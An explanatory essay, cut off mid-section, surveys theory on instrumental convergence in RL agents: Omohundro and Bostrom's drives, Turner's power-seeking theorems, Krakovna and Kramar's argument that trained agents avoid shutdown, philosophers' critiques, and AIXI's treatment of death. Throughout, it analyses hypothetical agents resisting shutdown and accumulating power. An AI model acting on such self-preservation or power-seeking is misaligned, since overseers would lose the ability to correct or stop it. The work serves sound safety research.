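# Which drives become convergent when agents are trained across thousands of environments

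## What a convergent drive is, and how agents are trained across many environments

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. A machine built to play chess and one built to make paperclips would both get further with more electricity and computing power, and neither could achieve anything once switched off. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the idea for idealised agents, which reason well about how to reach a goal they already have. But the agents that laboratories build get their behaviour from training, often across thousands or millions of different tasks. Only experiments can settle which of the predicted tendencies this training produces, and whether any of them outlast the conditions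 that made them useful.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expected systems that seek goals to model their own workings and improve themselves. They would express their goals as a utility function, which scores every outcome by how desirable it is, and guard that function against tampering. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

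Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short conference talk on the paper, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot cannot play chess once it is switched off, so it gives a very low score to any action that would let someone switch it off. It does not need to be programmed to fear death, as long as it can foresee consequences. It also has a reason to gather space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal. Agents have a similar reason to protect their goals. If an arsonist rewrites a book-loving agent so that it burns books, the agent will then work against everything it valued before. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, such as an agent that adds a taste for retribution to its goals and lets its rivals see this, to deter them.

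In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the idea and gave it its standard form. He called an instrumental goal convergent if attaining it would make the agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals, and discussed five of them, giving reasons as well as exceptions that later summaries tend to leave out.

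| Convergent goal | Why it helps | Where it may stop helping |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself may lose little when one copy ends |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | A future self with the same goals will keep serving them | Changing a goal can win a partner's trust in a bargain |
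| Cognitive enhancement, including information | Better predictions lead to better decisions | Reliable expert advice is at hand, or thinking costs more than it returns |
| Technological perfection | Better tools get more out of the same inputs | A tool costs more to develop or master than it saves |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power feed almost any project | The agent cannot turn the resources to use, or rivals already hold them |

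Later writers often gather most of these under the single word power, meaning roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from wherever the agent stands. Staying alive, holding resources and knowing more all add to it, as Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

Most of the exceptions concern the agent's situation rather than its final goal. Predicting what an agent will seek therefore requires a description of its environment, which for a trained agent means first the environments it was trained in.

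### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. For a delivery robot in an office building, the *state* is everything that matters about the present moment, such as the robot's location, its cargo and its battery charge. At each step the robot takes an *action*, such as rolling forward or plugging into the charger. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the robot a *reward*, a number that grades the result, such as one point for each parcel delivered. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot has observed to its next action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, such as the end of a working day, after which the environment resets. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the policy collects more reward.

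The quantity to maximise, in the standard formulation that Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward.

The discount factor γ can determine whether self-preservation is part of the best policy, even when the environment and reward stay the same. Suppose the robot's battery is nearly flat. The robot can deliver one parcel now for one point and then run out of power, or it can charge for ten steps and then deliver five parcels together for five points. With γ = 0.9, charging first is worth 5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.74 points, which beats the single point. With γ = 0.8, it is worth about 0.54, so the best policy is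 to deliver the one parcel and let the battery run out.

### From one environment to millions

An agent trained in only one building learns that particular building and may not cope with others. Researchers therefore train agents on an *environment distribution*, which is a set of environments and how often each one is sampled during training.

*Meta-reinforcement learning*, or meta-RL, uses such a distribution to train the ability to adapt. In a toy example from Beck and colleagues' survey, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and must reach a goal on the rim, whose position differs for each task. An ordinary learning algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of steps to learn one such task. A meta-trained agent needs only a handful of episodes, because it has already learned to search the rim, notice where the reward comes, and go straight there in the next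 episode.

Training involves two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the agent's weights over many tasks, and the inner loop is the agent's adaptation to its current task. In one common version, the weights stay fixed during the inner loop, so the agent adapts only through its memory. The agent plays several episodes of the same task in a row, and its score is the total reward over those episodes, averaged over tasks. Designers sometimes leave the first few episodes out of the score. Beck and colleagues point out that the agent then learns to take more risks when exploring, even if the tasks are the same, because failures in the unscored episodes don't lower its score.

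Meta-RL needs thousands of tasks before an agent generalises well, far more than anyone would want to write by hand. *Procedural generation* creates them with an algorithm. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator for small grid worlds that works backwards from a random goal, such as placing a red circle next to a green circle. It then picks a rule that produces a red circle, such as one that turns a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they are side by side. It can add further rules that produce the pyramid and the square, and so on back to the objects on the grid at the start. It also adds decoys, such as a yellow circle that makes the task impossible to complete in that attempt if the agent puts the purple square beside it. The agent sees neither the goal nor the rules and has to discover them by experiment. The largest collections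 contain three million distinct sets of rules.

All three million tasks are set in one kind of world. The agent has the same six actions in every task and can carry only one object at a time, and the generator supplies each object in the main chain of rules only once. An agent that learned to avoid combinations that had ruined an earlier attempt would be responding to this design, whatever its goal. Beck and colleagues note that, in practice, the tasks in a meta-RL distribution commonly share their states and actions, and differ only in the rewards, the starting positions and how actions change the world.

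In *open-ended training*, the space of tasks is very large, and the choice of tasks changes as the agent improves. On the same grid, a training program could begin with tasks where the red circle is already there. Once the agent solved these nearly every time, the program would replace them with tasks that need three or four transformations first. The environments an agent encounters therefore depend partly on its performance, so two runs of the same program may supply different ones.

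### Instrumental behaviour and learned drives

A robot that visits the charger whenever its battery runs low may be showing *instrumental behaviour*, which an agent adopts because it helps with its current goal and drops when it does not help. Or it may have a *learned drive*, a tendency that persists in situations where it no longer raises the agent's reward. Nobody can tell which by watching the robot as long as its battery still runs down.

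Omohundro uses "drive" more loosely than this, and Bostrom disliked the term because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns because trouble with the authorities would interfere with almost everything else they might want to do, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file. Strictly, both authors predict instrumental behaviour. An agent that reasons well leaves the charger alone once the battery no longer matters. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it now has less use for. Explaining a learned drive also requires an account of training, such as the argument that a means becomes a goal if it is rewarded often enough.

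Researchers can test this by putting the agent in an environment where the behaviour no longer helps it. For example, they can give the robot a battery that never empties and see whether it still makes the detour.

Psychologists have run a similar test on animals for decades. Bouton (2021) reviews the standard version in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets repellent by pairing them, away from the lever, with a drug that causes sickness. When the rats get the lever back, it delivers no pellets, so nothing they learn during the test can affect the result. Rats that press to get the pellets now press less, while rats that press out of habit carry on, even though they would refuse a pellet. The experimenters in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*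 used a milder method, without the drug. They let mice fill up before the test on the flavour they had earned in training, and mice with only limited training then pressed less.

Whether a rat's behaviour becomes a habit or stays goal-directed depends on more than how much training it gets. In one of Bouton's experiments, a tone signalled when pressing a lever could earn food, but only about half the tones brought any. After 66 sessions and roughly a thousand rewards, the rats still pressed less when the pellet lost its value. In a follow-up, rats that earned food during every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned it during half of them did not, even though Bouton and colleagues had matched the number of rewards. The same act, rewarded equally often, can therefore become a habit or stay goal-directed. (When the signal was the lever itself sliding into the cage, habits formed either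 way.) Varied training might not keep an artificial agent flexible in the same way, because Bouton explains the result by attention, which declines when a reward becomes predictable, and a neural network under training may not work like that.

When testing an artificial agent, the experimenter should keep its weights fixed, because otherwise the agent may learn the new situation during the test. The agent must also be able to tell that the situation has changed. If the gauge on the everlasting battery still reads "low", a trip to the charger shows only that the robot has wrong information. The trip should take time away from the robot's work, because a harmless leftover habit hardly matters. Finally, the agent has to remain competent. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish an agent that becomes inept in a new situation from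 one that competently pursues the wrong goal there, which they call *goal misgeneralization*. A robot that ends up at the charger because it got lost in an unfamiliar corridor is inept, but one that navigates there easily and stays while parcels pile up is a candidate for a learned drive.

### Three meanings of "convergent"

The word "convergent" is ambiguous too. A tendency may be called convergent because it is useful for many goals in one environment, because it is useful in many environments, or because independent training runs, each starting from different random weights, repeatedly produce it. Bostrom's definition requires both of the first two, and his conclusion about what many agents will pursue is close to the third.

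Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to that last step. Even if something would help many agents reach their goals, it does not follow that they will pursue it, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the thesis, questions an earlier step, arguing that the mathematical theorems on power-seeking make substantial assumptions about an agent's situation, so they give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

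The delivery robot shows that a drive can be convergent in one sense but not in another. In its own building, charging helps whether the job is parcels, cleaning or a night patrol, so charging is convergent across goals. In a building whose floors supply power continuously, charging helps with none of these jobs. Now suppose that ten training runs in the first building produce six robots that charge and four that never do, because early in training the trip to the charger seemed like wasted time. Charging would have helped those four just as much as the six, but they never learned to do it. Conversely, all ten robots might hug the left-hand wall only because every episode started there.

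An agent trained on a million environments can provide evidence about the second meaning, but little about the third, because it is still a single run. Repeating the largest runs takes a long time. Nikulin and colleagues report that it took five weeks to train Ada once, in the larger, unreleased environment on which they modelled their own.

The conclusions we can draw about convergence from an experiment depend on what varied in training (such as the goals, maps, rules or other agents), what stayed constant, what tendency appeared, and whether it persisted where it brought no benefit. The constants include things nobody thought of as part of the task, such as a time limit or the discount factor. For a robot that has learned to charge in a thousand different office buildings, the floor plans and errands varied, the need for a charger stayed constant, and the tendency is a regular trip to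 the socket. To find out whether that tendency persists without a benefit, someone would have to test the robot with a battery that never runs flat.

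## Theorems on power-seeking, and what they average over

To formalize the idea that some means serve a wide range of goals, one can fix an environment and count how many of an agent's possible goals make a given action the best one. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In it, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the environment, and the agent follows an optimal policy, which maximizes discounted reward. The theorems describe optimal behaviour for most reward functions in a single environment, and they do not model learning.

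### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues make the notion of power exact by averaging over goals. For a reward function R, write V(s) for the largest discounted total of reward that an agent starting in state s can collect. The power of s is then

(1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the total over the whole future into a rate per step, so power stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

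Suppose a delivery robot has two possible actions. One switches it off permanently. The other takes it to a hub, from which it can go to a workshop, a library or a garden, where it then stays permanently. The off state also has a reward, which the robot keeps receiving. Each state's reward is drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, because a robot at the hub can always go to the best of the three places.

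An action counts as power-seeking here if it leads to states with more power, so heading for the hub counts and switching off does not. The definition does not involve control over other agents. For a far-sighted agent, large differences in power come from moves it cannot quickly undo. If an agent can step back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two states differ in power by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for a discount factor γ of 0.99.

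### Counting arrangements of reward

These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If we were certain that the only reward was for being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for a comparison that holds whatever we assume about the rewards. They take any reward function and consider all the reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states, which they call its *orbit*. Then they count how many reward functions in the orbit make each action the better one.

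The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the robot's off state and the three rooms in 24 ways, with no reward for the hub. The off state gets each reward in six of them. The route through the hub takes one step longer, so the robot should prefer it when γ times the best room's reward exceeds the reward for being off.

| Reward for being off | Best room | Best action, γ = 0.9 | Best action, γ = 0.7 | Best action, γ = 0.4 |
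|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | Switch off | Switch off | Switch off |
| 3 | 4 | Hub | Switch off | Switch off |
| 2 | 4 | Hub | Hub | Switch off |
| 1 | 4 | Hub | Hub | Hub |

A patient robot should go to the hub in three of the four arrangements, and a very impatient one in only one. If switching off also took two steps, the delays would be equal, and the hub would be the better choice in three of the four arrangements at any discount factor.

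The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an arrangement of rewards makes switching off the better choice, exchanging the rewards of the off state and, say, the workshop makes the hub better. Since the swap never turns two different arrangements into the same one, at least as many arrangements favour the hub as favour switching off. Turner and colleagues prove one version for every discount factor, but it applies only where the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller, including its delays. Another version covers many more environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case as γ approaches 1.

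The paper illustrates this second version with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but replacing its score with arbitrary rewards. A ghost waits to the left, and touching it ends the game on a "game over" screen that never changes. The other directions lead to thousands of situations where the player could end up, so for most rewards the best policy does not go left.

The result concerns only where an agent ends up, so it is narrower than a summary such as "optimal agents avoid death" suggests. An agent may pass through one resting place on its way to another, although it cannot pass through death. Leading to a more powerful state also does not guarantee that an action is optimal for more rewards. In one example from Turner and colleagues, an action leads to a state with power 3/4 and its alternative to a state with power 2/3, yet the alternative is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn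 rewards. The more powerful state keeps one extra option open, but for most rewards the agent does not want that option and going there is a detour. Their claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture extrapolated from the theorems. They also point out that designers try to choose good rewards, so the rewards that real agents receive are not drawn at random from an orbit.

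### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Trained networks are rarely optimal, so these theorems do not apply to them directly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. A decision-maker here takes a setting, such as a utility function or the rewards for a training run, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from death to survival if some rearrangement turns every setting that makes it choose death into one that makes it choose survival.

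They reduce Pac-Man to three outcomes (death by the ghost, a cherry and an apple) and assign them utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Of the six possible arrangements, two give death the highest utility and four give it to a fruit. Two different swaps turn each arrangement that favours death into one that favours survival. In general, if n different swaps do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The earlier theorem showed only "at least as many". The robot at the fork has three such swaps, one for each room, which gives the ratio of three to one.

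Many procedures pass the test. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random passes trivially, and so does one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1. A simple learner also passes if it tries several actions, records their rewards and settles on the best. An agent fails if it chooses death whatever its setting.

The direction of the tendency depends on whether the agent chooses among actions or outcomes. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, with five possible actions at the start. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder were fatal. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward would climb down under only a fifth of the possible arrangements of rewards. An agent that chooses by where it will end up would mostly survive, because more outcomes are reachable by surviving. Turner and Tadepalli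 regard retargetability over actions as less worrying and less useful than retargetability over outcomes.

For learning algorithms, Turner and Tadepalli ask whether the player leaves the first room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to find the way out, so no choice of reward can make it leave. A better algorithm that explores three more rooms finds both a key in the first room and a sword further on. If it stays in the first room because the key has a higher reward than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more prone to produce power-seeking agents.

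The apparent strength of the tendency depends on how finely the theorist divides up the outcomes. If every possible game screen has its own reward, the bias towards leaving the first room is enormous, because far more screens lie outside it than inside. If reward depends only on the items the player carries, the argument from the key and the sword shows only that leaving is the better choice under at least half the arrangements.

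An option also has to be one the agent can find. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which a left-hand path leads easily to two end states. A right-hand path leads to three, but only one is easy to reach, and each of the others requires one particular action out of an astronomical number. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but a learner that has explored for any realistic length of time has more on the left. A theorem about the environment's full set of options could therefore wrongly predict that a trained agent would go right.

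### Many rewards in one environment, or many environments and one policy

All these results hold the environment fixed and vary the reward or some other setting. Training across thousands of environments does nearly the reverse. It changes the maps and rules from episode to episode and produces a single policy. "Most reward functions" then refers mainly to agents that nobody has trained, and the one trained agent may not be typical of them.

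The gap is smaller if the tasks differ in what they reward. If a trainer builds the robot's fork into thousands of buildings and rewards one of the four end states at random in each task, heading for the hub leads to the reward in three tasks out of four. A single network is trained on all of these tasks, so the count describes the training itself. But the trainer chooses the proportion. If no task rewards being off, the hub is always the right choice, and if nine tasks in ten do, it is right in only one in ten. A network that can see which end state carries the reward can also learn to head for the hub only when that helps. This would be instrumental behaviour, and the theorems don't imply that it would become a learned drive.

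Extending the count to varied environments is hard. Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that there is a natural probability distribution over everything an agent might desire, but no obvious one over every decision it might face. Anyone who writes a generator of training environments has to choose a distribution over decisions, and the theorems provide no basis for choosing one.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, sketches how broad training could lead to power-seeking. Agents train alongside one another on a wide range of tasks, and come to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions because these improved their performance in training. Turner offers this as an illustration and calls it "implausibly specific". In the sketch, an agent acquires a drive because training rewarded it, whereas the theorems in the same dissertation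 count goals regardless of how an agent acquired them.

### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the counting argument to include training. They divide an environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in the visited states are the best ones. This set usually contains many goals besides the intended one. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goal of reaching the end fits as well as the goal of reaching the coin. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent one goal from this set, with every goal equally likely.

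They then place the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down. Shutdown leads to a final state whose reward the agent receives only once, unlike the off state in the earlier example, whose reward it receives forever. The other actions lead into an unfamiliar region with some *recurrent* states, which the agent can be sure of returning to repeatedly. Suppose one of these is a charging dock. The agent's future visits to the dock, each discounted by how far off it is, might together equal 4 immediate visits.

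One goal in the set gives 10 points for shutdown, 2 for each visit to the dock and nothing elsewhere. With a discounted 4 visits, the dock is worth 4 × 2 = 8, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 2 and the dock 4 × 10 = 40, so the agent stays on. The swap turns any goal that favors shutdown into one that favors staying on, provided the discounted number of visits is greater than 1. Shutdown must have had the higher reward to be the better choice before the swap, and afterwards the dock gives that higher reward more than once. Krakovna and Kramar reason that the new goal fits the training record as well as the old one did, because the agent saw neither state in training.

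If the region has n recurrent states of this kind, each goal that makes the agent choose shutdown has n counterparts that make it avoid shutdown. These counterparts are all different because each assigns the high reward to a different state. Ignoring ties, the agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. That is 90 per cent with nine such states and 99 per cent with 99.

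The discount factor determines which states count towards n. Suppose the agent takes ten steps to reach a room and can return to it every ten steps after that. With γ = 0.9, its discounted visits total only about 0.59, so the swap fails and the room does not count. With γ = 0.95, they total about 1.57, so the room counts.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training, and that goal is a random draw from the compatible set.
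- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- From the new state, the agent cannot get back to any state it visited in training.

The argument depends on the ban on negative rewards. If each visit to the dock gave the agent −2 points and shutdown gave −1, shutdown would be the better choice. It would still be better after the swap, when shutdown would give −2 and the dock would give 4 × (−1) = −4. An agent that loses points at every step has a reason to stop early. The random draw is the most doubtful assumption for a real network, because a learning algorithm may favour some compatible goals over others, such as simpler ones. If it does, the fraction of goals that avoid shutdown is no longer the probability that the agent will avoid it.

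### What varied training would do to this result

Krakovna and Kramar do not discuss how the variety of training environments affects their result, but one can infer from the proof that the result depends much more on whether the agent encountered shutdown in training than on the number of environments. Suppose a robot trains in a million buildings, none of which has an off switch. Its training record then constrains the reward for being off no more than a record from one such building would. In a new building with a switch and nine recurrent states, the bound is still 90 per cent.

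Now suppose that some of the buildings did have a switch, and that the robot learned to press it at the end of a shift even when it could have gone on working. Any compatible goal that values the remaining work at 5 points must then value being off at 5 or more. Swapping that reward with the 1 point for an unfamiliar room would produce a goal under which the robot's behaviour in training was a mistake. The new goal would therefore not be compatible, and the theorem gives no bound. The robot might still resist shutdown in the new building, because a goal that values one of the unfamiliar rooms at 800 points is also compatible with its behaviour in training.

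In a third case, the robot could have pressed the switch during training but never did. Leaving the switch alone was the best policy only if being off was worth no more than carrying on, so the training record rules out goals that put a very high value on being off. If anything, a larger share of the remaining goals avoids shutdown. For the same reason, the original swap is valid only if the robot could not have reached the unfamiliar states from the training ones. If it could have gone to the dock during training and didn't, a goal that makes the dock hugely rewarding does not fit the record.

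This reasoning assumes that being off is the same state in every building. Under the strict definition of a state, being off in building 1,000,001 is a new state, and training in other buildings doesn't constrain its reward. Whether the robot applies what it learned about other switches to this one depends on whether its network represents them as the same kind of thing. This can't be determined from the theorem, which treats the rewards of different states as unrelated numbers.

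More varied training also makes the last assumption on the list harder to satisfy, because the more an agent has seen, the fewer situations it can face where every state it can reach is new to it. If training had already covered five of the nine recurrent states, the theorem would no longer apply as stated, and a version limited to the other four would guarantee 4/5 instead of 9/10.

### Random desires and actual agents

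Philosophers have mostly questioned what such counts imply about how an agent will behave. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The draw favours no possible future over any other, and how much the agent values one future is independent of how much it values another. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. Gallow nevertheless finds three biases, all weaker than what Bostrom had in mind.

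One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with only one possible outcome is a single random draw, while the value of an act with two equally likely outcomes is the average of two draws, which varies less. Among three or more acts, the one whose value varies most is the most likely to rank first, and also the most likely to rank last. The effect can be modest. In an example with three acts, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. Gallow sees no reason why gathering resources or improving one's own mind should generally leave less to chance, and some reason to expect the opposite.

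The agent is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that make it take the first prize. It keeps them more often than not, because the better of two random values is usually higher than the value of a prize fixed in advance. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

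The remaining bias, towards choices that allow more choices later, resembles Turner and colleagues' result. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of tomorrow's. With five prizes in all, today's is the best only one time in five, so the agent usually waits. Given any two complete plans, each is still equally likely to be the better one, but most plans begin by waiting.

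Gallow denies that this amounts to self-preservation. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices later. A preference for more choices can therefore put the agent's life at risk. In the robot's building and in Pac-Man, surviving keeps future choices available because of how the environment is built.

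In reply to critics, Gallow suggested that anyone who rejects these conclusions should dispute the probability distribution over desires and propose a better one. This is a fair challenge for a trained agent, because training produces some goals far more often than others. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes the more basic argument that Bostrom's reasoning also requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

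Thorstad is concerned with how much the argument for catastrophic risk requires, and separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization:* some things would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

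Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank illustrated the gap between *Goal Realization* and *Goal Pursuit*. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is a much stronger claim than either, since many people pursue money but hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. That would help explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent would try.

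Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose a designer replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the robot's hub still leads to three rooms, the counting argument implies that a patient robot should now choose the hub in only 3 of 13 arrangements. Designers could then make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. It is more plausible that a sensible agent would regard all that sheep-counting as much the same as being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it would choose. This weakens any result that gives each state its own independent reward, including Krakovna and Kramar's.

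Another objection is that a rearrangement of an agent's values can be possible without being likely. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not one Thorstad could easily have ended up with, and adding more crimes to the list does not make a criminal character more likely. The same might be true of an agent trained in reasonably well-chosen environments. This is a good reply to the assumption that values are drawn at random, but it depends on training working reasonably well. Thorstad also expects broader training to leave less room for misgeneralization, which needs to be tested by experiment.

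Tarsney accepts much of this criticism and tries to state what remains true. In Tarsney's model, an agent makes a series of choices, and its power at any point is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Its goals are random in a looser sense than Gallow's. No outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one path offers every lottery that another does and others too, the agent is more likely to take it. If the path extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it.

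With some idealisation, this result covers survival. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, and it could presumably have had the same one by staying alive and doing nothing. The result also covers information that an agent can get without giving anything up, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned. Gallow considers it uninteresting that power is useful when gaining it requires no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that the result also implies that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Power is most attractive when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. The result predicts much less when the agent has many rivals of similar strength.

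Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no notion of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers to rule out the tenth, which makes a good outcome certain instead of 11/12 likely. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers to raise its probability, because 1/4 is better than 1/9. Which option a random agent is likelier to choose depends on which kind of goal is more common, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the process that gives agents their goals.

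## An ideal agent for every computable environment, and when it avoids death

Gallow saw no obvious probability distribution over all the decisions an agent might face. One candidate, from the theory of computation, includes every environment that a computer program can describe and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No training set could be more varied. Theorists have worked out which agent does best on average under this distribution, and when such an agent tries to stay alive.

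### Scoring an agent on every computable environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used this distribution to define the intelligence of a machine. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is one environment. E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards are never negative and total at most 1, a limit that makes a discount factor unnecessary. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. Each environment determines what it rewards, so goals vary along with maps and rules.

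The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the score does too, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow negative rewards and construct languages that give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward r becomes −r. With such a language, an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero, because it loses in the mirror image whatever it gains in the original. A robot that always heads for the charger, whatever the reward, would therefore score zero.

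### AIXI

Hutter devised the agent with the highest possible score and called it AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple version in one line:

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here k is the present step, m is the last step of the agent's life, and a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs for which a universal machine U, given q and the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. This sum is the weight of one possible history. AIXI multiplies each history's future reward by its weight, then works backwards from step m, summing over the environment's possible responses and choosing the best action at each step.

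Suppose only two programs fit what a robot has seen so far. A wall socket works in the first program and is dead in the second, which is two bits longer. The first program has four times the weight, so the robot has good reason to try the socket. If the socket gives no power, the first program no longer fits and drops out of the sum.

AIXI therefore adapts within a single life, as a meta-trained agent does in its inner loop, but it has no outer loop and starts out knowing nothing about our world. Hutter remarks that a robot controlled by AIXI would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. He leaves open whether an agent can learn self-preservation or needs some of it built in.

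### Death as missing probability

Some programs print observations for a while, say 50 steps, and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. As a result, the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the amount by which the probabilities of the next observations fall short of 1 as the probability that the agent dies. If the possible next observations have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying at this step. In this theory, an agent is a rule that turns a history ending in an observation into an action, so it never acts again if it receives no further observation.

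Death implicitly has a value of 0, because a policy's value is its expected discounted reward and a history that has ended adds nothing further to that sum. Martin and colleagues make this precise by constructing a second version of any environment, in which the missing probability goes to an extra "death" observation. This observation has a reward of 0 and repeats forever whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same value in both environments because all the added terms are zero.

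The two main theorems concern an agent that knows its true environment from the start. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available, because death has a value of 0, which is better than any negative total.

### The same building with every reward one point lower

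Suppose the delivery robot has three options. Driving carefully earns 0.6 per step with no risk. Driving fast earns 0.9 per step, but the robot has a 0.1 chance at each step of crashing and dying before it gets the reward. Driving into the stairwell destroys it at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, careful driving is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The value V of fast driving satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.9V), because the robot survives the step with probability 0.9, collects its reward and then faces the same future, so V is about 4.26.

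Now subtract 1 from every reward.

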